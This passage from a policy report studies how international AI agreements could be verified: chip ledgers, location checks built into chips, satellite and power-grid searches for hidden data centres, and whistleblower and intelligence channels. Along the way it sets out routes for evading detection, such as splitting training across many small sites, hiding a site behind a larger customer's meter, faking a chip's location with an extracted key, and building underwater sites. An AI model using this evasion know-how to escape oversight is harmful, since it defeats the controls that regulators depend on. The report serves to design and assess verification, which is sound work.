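| CNAS, 2024, median | 103,000 | 5 | 142 days |
| Epoch, to end of 2025, low | 290,000 | 14 | 50 days |
| Scher, high | 500,000 | 25 | 29 days |
| Epoch, to end of 2025, median | 660,000 | 33 | 22 days |
| Epoch, to end of 2025, high | 1.6 million | 80 | 9 days |

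If Scher's low figure is right, the inventory would probably be adequate. His high figure would leave enough chips for a project larger than the one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, so the inventory could miss a serious competitor.

The times for smuggled chips are too pessimistic, because the chips are scattered among many buyers. Sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, so collecting 20,000 would mean combining up to 100 such orders. But the two biggest alleged schemes each involved more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

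Scher expects the number of missing chips to fall over time as they wear out and monitoring continues, though he knows of no good estimate of how long the chips last. But the compute needed for a given capability is falling too. If it falls by two-thirds each year, 10,000 working chips could do as much in two years as 90,000 can today. Nearly nine-tenths of the missing chips would have to fail in that time to offset the gain.

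### Old chips, Chinese chips and gaming cards

A ledger that starts by recording new chips as they leave the factory would omit every chip already sold. Scher and colleagues propose tracing those chips through several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Inspectors would then visit the buyers. They think the sales records would offer some protection even against secret government projects, since a classified programme probably bought its chips through a traceable supplier.

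If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips made after the ledger began would provide about 62% of the total after one year and 85% after two. But the older chips would still exist, and 20,000 of them would be enough. An agreement that limited AI development might also reduce chip sales, in which case the older chips would remain important for longer.

China makes only a small share of the world's AI chips, but those chips are a larger part of the inventory problem. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even so, the 907,000 Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 equal roughly 680,000 H100s, enough for 34 projects of 20,000 H100-equivalents each.

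Outsiders estimate Huawei's chip output from sales figures and news reports, and the margin of error is so large that several such projects could easily go unnoticed. Baker's factory checks would narrow it, but only if China let inspectors into its chip plants. Without that access, an overseer could use China's imports of chipmaking machines and memory to estimate the most chips it could plausibly make, but not the actual number.

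Gaming cards are another gap, because they can do some of the same calculations and no proposal would register every home computer. If a gaming card had a third of an H100's speed, a project would need 60,000 of them to match 20,000 H100s, and probably more in practice because gaming cards have less memory and slower links to one another. Scher considers this method very vulnerable to detection. It would become more practical if the compute needed for a dangerous model kept falling, and the overseer would then have to decide whether to extend the ledger to a far larger market.

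### Location checks built into chips

A chip could help to keep its own entry up to date by proving roughly where it is. In the leading method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

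Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds over fibre, it is at most 1,000 km away and cannot be in Beijing. A slow response is much weaker evidence of location, because ordinary network delays can also cause it. The method can confirm that a chip is in the right region, but not which building it is in.

Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the secret key could fake the chip's location, and they think the chips would probably need better protection against tampering. Avellar adds that the location check reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using it as a first check, followed by a video call or a visit when something looks wrong.

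Tavenner reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check. They judged that only physical inspections and this signal-based method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signal-based method. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, because a signal can only provide a lead.

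In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By mid-November it was part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department could choose inspections instead of signals. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise visits. This criticism is fair, because an owner who knows the inspection date has time to prepare.

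The chip industry has publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Avellar's report says manufacturers could add the signal-based check through a software update, so it might also work on some chips already sold if their owners installed it.

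For now, American enforcement uses older methods. Officials have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought might be diverted to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Even if the Act passes, it will cover only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. According to Epoch, 72% of the world's AI computing power is inside the country, and it would have no location check. The location data would also go to American officials, who would have to agree to share it with an international body. The Act would be useful mainly because it would make manufacturers build the system, which other governments could later ask them to switch on everywhere.

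### Who uses the chips, and for what

Even a ledger that correctly recorded every chip's location and owner would not be a list of AI projects. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents serve its AI laboratory, its search engine and advertising, and outside customers who rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic would barely appear in the ledger, because they rent nearly all their computing power.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was looking into it. A ledger would not have revealed a problem with those chips, because they stayed in Malaysia. Tech Policy Press makes the same objection to location tracking in general, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model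 for an intermediary with ties to China.

Public information doesn't fill this gap. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, which helps account for the largest renters. An undeclared project would not be among those five, so the overseer would also need the cloud companies' customer records.

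Customer records would still not show whether a renter was training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres log what their chips do, and that inspectors verify enough of the log to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. For example, a site with 100,000 H100s provides 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 35 million at 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation. Verifying 90% of the log would leave 21.6 million chip-hours, too few for the run, but verifying only 80% would leave 43 million, which is enough. The calculation also has to include other sites, because a developer could combine unverified hours from several of them.

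Such a log is hard to verify when the owner wants to keep its work secret. Meters inside the chips could record how much computing they do, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites assessments that found no working prototypes. It quotes one estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. If the leading manufacturers started now, they would reach that point between 2032 and the end of 2034.

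## Finding undeclared computing sites

A complete chip ledger could show that 50,000 chips are missing, but not which building they are in. Someone would still have to find the building, usually from outside and often without the owner's help. Every site that runs AI chips needs construction work, electricity and cooling, and outsiders can look for traces of all three. Smaller sites leave fewer traces, and the smallest leave hardly any.

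### What outsiders can see

Construction is usually the earliest sign. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings, and Epoch AI uses them to date the stages of each project in its public catalogue. Sharper commercial images show cooling units, generators and substations, and thermal images from drones can help show whether a site is running. The signs vary by country and company. In China, for example, a substation often sits inside a plain rectangular building. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips, but it has no obvious cooling fans outside and so lacks the most useful visual clue. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips give off more heat in the same space.

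An AI site also draws a large load day and night, while most businesses use far less when they are closed. The local utility can see this in its meter readings, but a foreign observer normally can't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that suppliers' documents could also reveal a hidden site, because data centres contain many specialised components besides chips. An image seldom shows what a building is for, which supports the paper's view that satellite and infrared images are especially useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites.

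Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions can also reveal a site, but only to sensors placed near it. These sensors can confirm a suspicion about one building but can't be used to search a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the cooling and power signals fade as a site shrinks.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Cooling equipment outside | Who else uses power like this |
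|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, large hospitals, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and a great many other businesses |

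The site in the first row stands out because its 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment that normally serves a much larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a supermarket's, and a 100-chip site fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

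Electricity use is less distinctive, even at the top of the table. A utility will certainly notice a customer that draws 10 MW around the clock, but that customer could be a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have counted 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Power data and satellite images work better together, since a building that looks ordinary from above may use an unusually large amount of electricity.

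### How good is the 10 MW line?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents can mostly be detected, chiefly by satellite, if nobody is hiding them, and that detection drops sharply below that size. This threshold rests on a single test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer, a researcher, built to tell data centres from other buildings. The classifier recognised every site in the sample that used more than 10 MW and missed all four that used less, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

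Four sites is a very small sample. A classifier that finds half of all small data centres would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. None of the misses were between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true drop in detection could come anywhere in that range. The strength of the perfect score above 10 MW also depends on how many sites were tested. A classifier that misses one large site in ten would still find ten out of ten about a third of the time.

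Koopmanschap and Barten say the 10,000 figure comes from one piece of open research. They think more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may already be able to. This is plausible. But the test is biased in the other direction, because Clymer could only score the classifier on data centres whose locations he already knew, which excludes well-hidden sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Their only firm upper limit on the size of a hidden site is the number of chips with no traceable owner, which may be on the order of a million. That limit is not very reassuring, because 20,000 H100s are enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

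The line also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If compute requirements fall threefold each year, a project that takes 20,000 H100-equivalents today will take about 2,200 in two years. A satellite search that would probably find the project now might well miss it then. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an agreement. Monitoring known sites and tracking new chips become more expensive as thresholds fall, but they can still work.

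They add that if an overseer could track every new chip, it would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no more chips could reach a hidden site afterwards.

### Splitting a project across many sites

Until now, larger AI projects have needed larger sites, but distributed training weakens that link. In ordinary training, all the chips work on the same version of the model and constantly exchange updates over connections of 400 gigabits per second or more, so developers put them in one place. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine their results. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) says this could in theory work over connections slower than 100 megabits per second, which is ordinary broadband.

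Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated how large a training run a developer could do at unregistered sites under the strictest registration rule yet proposed. That rule, from the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. In the simulation, two sites and $1.6 million of hardware are enough for 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the same draft would ban training. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 34 sites and $31 million, and one of 10^26 FLOP takes about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion.

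The cost rises so steeply because the copies of the model diverge more as their number grows and small sites have too little memory for a large model. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 run would produce a model no better than an ordinary run of 2.1×10^25. A compute threshold therefore overstates the danger of a distributed project, in this case by counting almost five times the compute that an ordinary run would need.

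The simulation's figures are more reliable for small numbers of sites than for large ones. The experiments behind it used at most 16 copies of a model, so a figure for 34 copies is a modest extrapolation, while one for thousands is closer to a guess. The largest published training run of this kind used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. Rahman also notes that new techniques could make distributed training more efficient than the simulation assumes.

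Rahman considers monitoring internet traffic almost useless for finding such a network, since the traffic is encrypted and no heavier than a household's. Extending the registration rule to any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory would help more, because a developer would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Distributed training would still be possible, but each extra site would make it more likely that somebody notices.

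### A 16-chip site on the power grid

Rahman thinks sites below the registration limit would escape both thermal and electrical detection. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined the electrical claim and reached a more hopeful conclusion, at least for a country searching its own grid.

The calculation starts with the power that 16 H100s need. A server with eight of them is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip, and in practice runs at about 80% of that, so 16 chips use roughly 16 kW. Cooling adds about 60%, for a total of 26 kW. The average American household uses 1.2 kW, so the site uses as much as about 20 homes. Newer chips lower this to between 15 and 18 kW for the same computing capacity. (Once cooling is included, 10 MW also supports only about 6,000 H100s, so the satellite test may be somewhat better than Koopmanschap and Barten's round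 number suggests.)

A site of this kind stands out by its metered electricity use. It uses far more electricity than a home, and only about 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. Parshall narrows the search further with the load factor, a customer's average load divided by its peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night, while a site that trains models around the clock stays close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that average at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. The share is far smaller in a computer model of buildings across America, about 8 in 492,000.

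If the first source's share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 places to check. If the second source's share held, they would have about 14. Either number is manageable, but both shares come from buildings that use at least about twice as much power as a 16-chip site, so they may not hold for buildings that use less.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that even a steady load of 100 kW is not distinctive, because the United States has millions of mid-size businesses with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock operations. Parshall's figures, however, suggest that very few buildings have loads as steady as an AI site's.

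Utilities could in principle look for undeclared sites from further up the grid, on the roughly 200,000 feeder lines that carry power from American substations to neighbourhoods. Parshall added power records from real training jobs to measurements from a university campus in California and tested whether a detector could pick up a 16-chip site switching on. The detector succeeded at least 98% of the time at one building's main meter, but did no better than chance on the campus's main supply, where the total load is much larger. False alarms are another obstacle, because one a day on each feeder line would add up to about six million a month across the country.

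### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

A small computing site is much harder to find if it shares a meter with a factory, a hospital or an office complex. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice the extra load if the host uses at least five times as much power as the computing site. About 235,000 American facilities are large enough to hide 16 chips this way. Electricity data cannot narrow the list further, so inspectors have to visit the facilities.

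Random visits sound hopeless, but they work better than one might expect, because inspectors need to find only one site of a network to learn that it exists. If k hidden sites lie among N candidates, each random visit has a k/N chance of reaching one of them. The chance that n visits find at least one is about:

1 − (1 − k/N)^n

Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each. If there are 235,000 candidate sites, a visit to one chosen at random has a 0.055% chance of finding one of the 130. Inspectors would need about 5,400 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one, because (1 − 130/235,000)^5,400 is about 0.05. Spread over two years, that is 2,700 visits a year, compared with about 30,000 a year by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency.

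Smaller runs are harder to catch. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 sites, so the formula gives about 54,000 visits. The formula allows inspectors to draw the same building twice. If they never return to a building, they need about 48,000 visits, or 24,000 a year. Parshall's exact calculation is the one the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to decide how many containers of nuclear material to open.

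The table gives Parshall's results for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, assuming inspectors know how large the sites are.

| Training run | 16-chip sites | Visits a year | 128-chip sites | Visits a year | 2,048-chip sites | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 2 | 8,239 | 1 | 329 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 18 | 1,627 | 1 | 329 |
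| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 174 | 181 | 12 | 77 |

Larger computing sites are easier to find because few facilities use enough power to hide them. A site with 2,048 chips uses 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand American sites use at least five times that much. Larger training runs are also easier to find because they need more sites. Small runs at very small sites are therefore the hardest for inspectors to detect.

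The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which supplied the 16-chip limit, would ban training runs of 10^24 FLOP or more, a threshold below the range of Parshall's table. A run of that size needs one or two sites. By the same method, a 95% chance of finding one of them takes between 91,000 and 112,000 visits a year, three or four times as many as the workplace agency makes. The sampling works well for limits of 10^26 FLOP and above, but it would be a poor way to enforce the draft's limit.

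The two-year window is less arbitrary than it looks. A very long training run is not worth starting, because someone who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. An Epoch AI model from 2022 puts the longest sensible run at:

T = 1 ÷ (growth in chip performance per dollar + growth in training efficiency + growth in spending)

All three are continuous yearly rates. At current rates, the answer is about four and a half months. Rahman and Parshall estimate that it would be 740 days under a treaty that slowed progress considerably.

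Finishing sooner would not make a developer harder to detect. To complete the 10^26 run in four and a half months instead of two years, it would need about 700 sites instead of 130. Each visit would then be more than five times as likely to find one, which almost exactly offsets the shorter time available for inspections. In either case, about 2,700 visits a year would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one site.

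### Where the estimate could be wrong

The table's figures depend on several assumptions, and most of them favour the inspectors. One is that inspectors know how large the hidden sites are, which they probably won't. If they have to prepare for every size, the worst case rises from 24,000 visits a year to about 40,000 for a run of 10^25, and from 2,600 to 6,700 for 10^26.

The table also assumes that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. Parshall has no data on this. If visits succeed half the time, the count for 10^25 doubles to 48,000. About 116,000 American commercial buildings report having a data-centre room, so an inspector would often find a room full of servers and have to work out whether any of them contained undeclared AI chips. Repeat visits help less than the arithmetic implies, since an inspector is likely to miss chips at a site where an earlier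 inspector missed them.

Another assumption is that electricity data will reveal any site that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. Parshall tested a very simple version of this check, which flags a meter when its monthly consumption rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. It missed 17% to 26% of the simulated sites it should have caught. If those sites go back into the pool for random visits, the number of visits nearly doubles. Better methods would presumably miss fewer, but Parshall has not measured their error rates.

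The building counts are for the United States and come partly from a 2018 survey. Countries with more heavy industry would have more places to hide a site, and having fewer electricity records would make the list of candidates less certain. The estimate also leaves out sites that generate their own power and assumes that inspectors can trust the meters. These simplifications are reasonable for a government looking for a private developer on its own territory. It would still need the legal right to examine electricity use, which is easier to get for businesses than for homes.

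### Utilities that have searched for hidden loads

Utilities have been finding hidden loads of about this size for years. The best-documented search took place in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates from police files that each grower used 20 to 32 kW for lighting, which suggests 3,000 to 4,800 sites. The number would be lower, perhaps 1,200 to 1,700, if ventilation and cooling used as much power as they do in American grow-houses.

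Before the search, the province's utility, BC Hydro, recorded only about 430 to 590 electricity thefts a year. It then installed smart meters and analysed their readings for suspicious patterns. From 2015 it also compared the power entering each feeder line with the total recorded by customers' meters on that line, using about 9,100 measurement points. Where the two did not match, it sent investigators. BC Hydro credits the smart-meter programme as a whole with cutting theft by more than 80%.

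This is encouraging for anyone who wants to find small AI sites, but it does not mean that 80% of growers were detected. Some may have moved away, given up or started paying for their power. Theft had also been falling for several years before the comparison along feeder lines began. And a cut of 80% still leaves about 170 gigawatt-hours stolen a year, enough for 600 to 960 sites by the higher estimate. The province's programme could be a success even if it missed a few hundred growers, but an AI inventory could not be if it missed that many sites, because 130 are enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

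The growers were also easier to find because theft leaves a gap between the power a utility sends out and the power it bills for. But BC Hydro's method of comparing feeder lines with meters would not find a developer that pays for its electricity. A utility would have to look for steady, heavy use, as Sacramento's utility did when it sent police the addresses of homes that averaged more than about 3.8 kW. A 16-chip site uses about 26 kW, roughly seven times as much, but it could be in a business district where that is unremarkable.

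Searches for secret cryptocurrency mines are closer to the AI case, because miners also run racks of computers around the clock. Parshall collected several examples. Iranian officials said they had seized 240,000 mining machines over three years, and one of them estimated that about 700,000 were still running. If that is right, the state had found about a quarter of the machines. In China, which banned mining in 2021, the country's recorded share of the world's Bitcoin computing fell to almost nothing in August and was back at 22% in September. Researchers at Cambridge took this as a sign of substantial underground mining. The figure shows how much computing can continue despite a government ban, but it doesn't measure how well searching electricity data for miners works, because the Chinese government published its order to do so only that September.

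### When the state itself hides the site

In all of these cases the government wanted to find the computers. A government running a secret project can order its utility to withhold the meter readings, keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace and refuse inspectors. Rahman rated six countermeasures to distributed training, and none scored high against a state. A chip registry, short-notice inspections and a memory limit scored "medium", and the other three scored lower.

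International inspectors could not search at random and would need a good reason to choose each site. Under their last nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia each allowed up to 18 inspections a year. With the American figures for a 10^26 run, 18 random visits a year would have about a 2% chance of finding a site within two years. Even 240 a year, about as many industrial inspections as the chemical weapons inspectorate carries out worldwide, would have only a 23% chance.

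Satellites can search for undeclared sites without any state's permission, and they are most useful while a site is still under construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reaches this conclusion about a seabed data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing undersea cables could easily deliver, and the sea would cool it. Once it was running, its heat would probably be invisible at the surface except in shallow, calm water. Listening for it would work slightly better, but it would be hard to tell what was making the noise.

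Building it would attract much more attention. The chips would need pressure-resistant steel hulls. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and they do so in a few large, well-known shipyards. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the right kind of power cable, and commercial ships carry transponders that outsiders can track. Repairs would give observers more chances to notice the site. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and some of them could not wait for a ship to raise the hull.

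Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site much less likely than one underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building. Construction crews and heavy power lines are common on land, so they are less likely to reveal a hidden site there than at sea. Koopmanschap and Barten describe active concealment as under-investigated, and no one seems to have estimated the probability of detecting it.

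Size still limits what a state can hide on land. A site with 20,000 H100s would use about 32 MW, and Parshall estimates that only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use more than five times that much power. They are refineries, steel mills, smelters, chemical complexes and chip factories, all well documented. Foreign analysts could draw up a similar list for most countries and photograph every site on it regularly. They would see new halls and cooling equipment, but they might see nothing if the state put the chips in an existing hall and used the factory's existing cooling.

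## What staff, whistleblowers and intelligence services can reveal

A state that put 20,000 AI chips in an old factory hall might hide them from satellites, but many people would still know about them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, people with information about an undeclared site would include the researchers, the officials who approved the project, builders, guards, maintenance crews, suppliers, and purchasing and legal staff. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds local residents. A better-hidden site, such as an underground hall, usually takes more people to build, so more people would know about it.

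The research staff alone can be large. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. These lists mostly leave out the people who built and ran the data centres.

### Three ways to hear from insiders

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. Three use devices in or around the chips. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

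A whistleblower programme first needs to give staff a safe way to talk. Encrypted messages do not protect people whose employer controls their computer or has cameras where they work. Employers could instead send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that inspectors have secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. A company like TSMC, with around 100,000 employees, could not send everyone. A developer might also leave people out or send impostors, although the impostors could report the deception.

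Staff also need to know what their employer has declared, because a technician may know a site well without knowing that it is missing from the inventory. The proposal would let employees check the relevant declarations in a supervised room where neither the employer nor the inspectors can see the screen. This should be easier for an inventory than for most AI rules, since the technician only has to look for one address.

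Interviews can expose what the interviewee meant to hide, for example through inconsistent answers. They need the employer's cooperation and an agreed list of topics. Scher and Thiergart would hold them in neutral places with guarantees of safety. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests funding research into better lie detectors, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend this because governments could abuse them.

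Intelligence services can use informers, intercepted communications and hacking without the other state's cooperation. States with weak services would have to rely on states with stronger ones. An international body could do its own spying, but its members would then have created a new intelligence threat to themselves.

These methods could start soonest because they require no new technology, whereas most of the chip-based methods still need years of engineering. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in under a year. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A state could weaken these methods by choosing a small group, vetting it carefully and keeping it under surveillance. Scher compared 28 ways of checking restrictions on AI research and judged whistleblowers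 and intelligence likely to be the most effective against secret projects. Even so, they may well not be very effective.

### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose a project has m insiders, and each independently has a probability p of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

At p = 1%, this gives 39% for 50 insiders and 99% for 500. Nobody has measured p for AI projects, but *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated it from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

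| Chance that one insider reports in a year | 50 insiders | 500 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.0245% (FBI forensics) | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.0004% (PRISM) | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Even Grimes's highest rate is about 40 times lower than 1%. He chose his assumptions to produce low figures, such as counting all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as insiders. If only 1,000 knew about PRISM, the rate would be 30 times higher. But he also used only secrets that came out, which pushes his estimates up. The true rate for an AI project could lie almost anywhere in the table.

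Reports may also come too late. If each insider has a 1% chance of reporting a project per year, the chance of at least one report during a three-month training run is about 72% with 500 insiders and 12% with 50. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers notable whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. At least two-thirds of the 30 whistleblowers first spoke up within a year of discovering the problem, but half of them went to someone inside their own organisation, which would not have helped an outside overseer.

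The formula's weakest assumption is that insiders decide independently. Secret projects select staff for loyalty, so if one insider is loyal, the others tend to be too. Suppose that in half of all secret projects each insider has a 2% chance of reporting, and in the other half nobody would ever report. The average is still 1%, but the chance of hearing about a project with 500 insiders falls from 99% to 50%. Adding insiders barely raises that chance, because new staff in a wholly loyal project wouldn't report it either.

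One arrest can also scare hundreds of other staff into silence. In Beri and Baker's sample, between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. At least 87% seemed to have moral motives. The sample includes only people who reported anyway and succeeded, so it can't show how many others kept quiet.

Compartments reduce m. If a project employs 500 people but only 20 know that it is undeclared, then m is 20 and the chance of a report at p = 1% is 18%. If the state let staff check the declaration, m would rise back towards 500.

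Rewards might raise p. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests copying the scheme. But a secret government project might never pay a penalty, so the money would have to come from another source. Scher and colleagues also warn that governments may see such payments as bribing their citizens to defect. Rewards also attract false reports, which is a reason to pay only after independent confirmation. The Commission received more than 18,000 tips in 2023, and an AI overseer would need enough staff to sort through the tips it received.

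### Following a few hundred researchers

An overseer could also approach the people most likely to be involved instead of waiting for a report. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 names on publications about six models or model families, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish full lists. They think the group critical to frontier development is much smaller, probably in the hundreds. The evidence for this smaller figure is thin, consisting mainly of a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget.

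Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, and the researcher's own government could monitor the interview for misconduct. The treaty would also provide for tracking where those researchers work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. A precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, Russia and others set up in the 1990s to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

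The main benefit for an inventory would be noticing when several specialists disappear from public work at once. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A similar drop in publications would be weaker evidence in AI, because many companies already keep their research to themselves.

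Tracking the best-known people would not be enough. According to a guess in the MIRI post on covert projects, progress in algorithms would continue at about a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work. A secret project could also use people who are on nobody's list. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists only 199 authors, and the paper on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model lists 168.

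Monitoring researchers would considerably restrict their liberty. A state would watch people because of their skills, without suspecting them of anything, and foreign officials would question them about their work. A government could use the same powers against critics or to stop legitimate research, as Scher acknowledges. A list of key scientists is also dangerous for the scientists. In June 2025, Israel killed several of Iran's leading nuclear experts. Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, and propose narrow powers, shared control and transparency. They argue that an unrestrained race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That argument might justify the monitoring as part of a treaty to stop superintelligence, but it is much less persuasive for an inventory alone. Whistleblower programmes intrude far less, because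 people choose whether to speak.

Automated AI research weakens all of these methods. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. If each insider had a 1% chance of reporting a project within a year, cutting the number of insiders from 500 to 50 would lower the chance of at least one report from 99% to 39%. Managers, builders and maintenance crews would remain, but a small site might need only a technician or two. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests training automated engineers to report violations. Someone could remove that training, but whoever did so would be another human insider who might talk.

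### Whistleblower law in the EU, the United States and China

The EU has the broadest protection. Its Whistleblower Directive requires confidential reporting channels and forbids retaliation, and the AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of the Act, as *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) explains. The extension took effect in August 2026, but the AI Office had already opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. However, the AI Act's military exemption limits this protection, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

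A confidential channel may not be enough to protect a whistleblower, because an employer can use an audit's timing or focus to guess who reported a problem. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* looks for ways to choose audits so that nobody can infer an individual report from them. This seems feasible for declared sites, where inspectors can mix visits prompted by reports with routine ones. It is much harder for an undeclared site, because a visit there reveals that inspectors had some source of information about it.

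The United States has no general federal law that protects private employees who warn about AI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, and building an unannounced model is usually legal. California's AI law also protects some warnings about catastrophic dangers, defined as those involving more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Its special protections cover only staff whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, so they would not help an electrician at a data centre.

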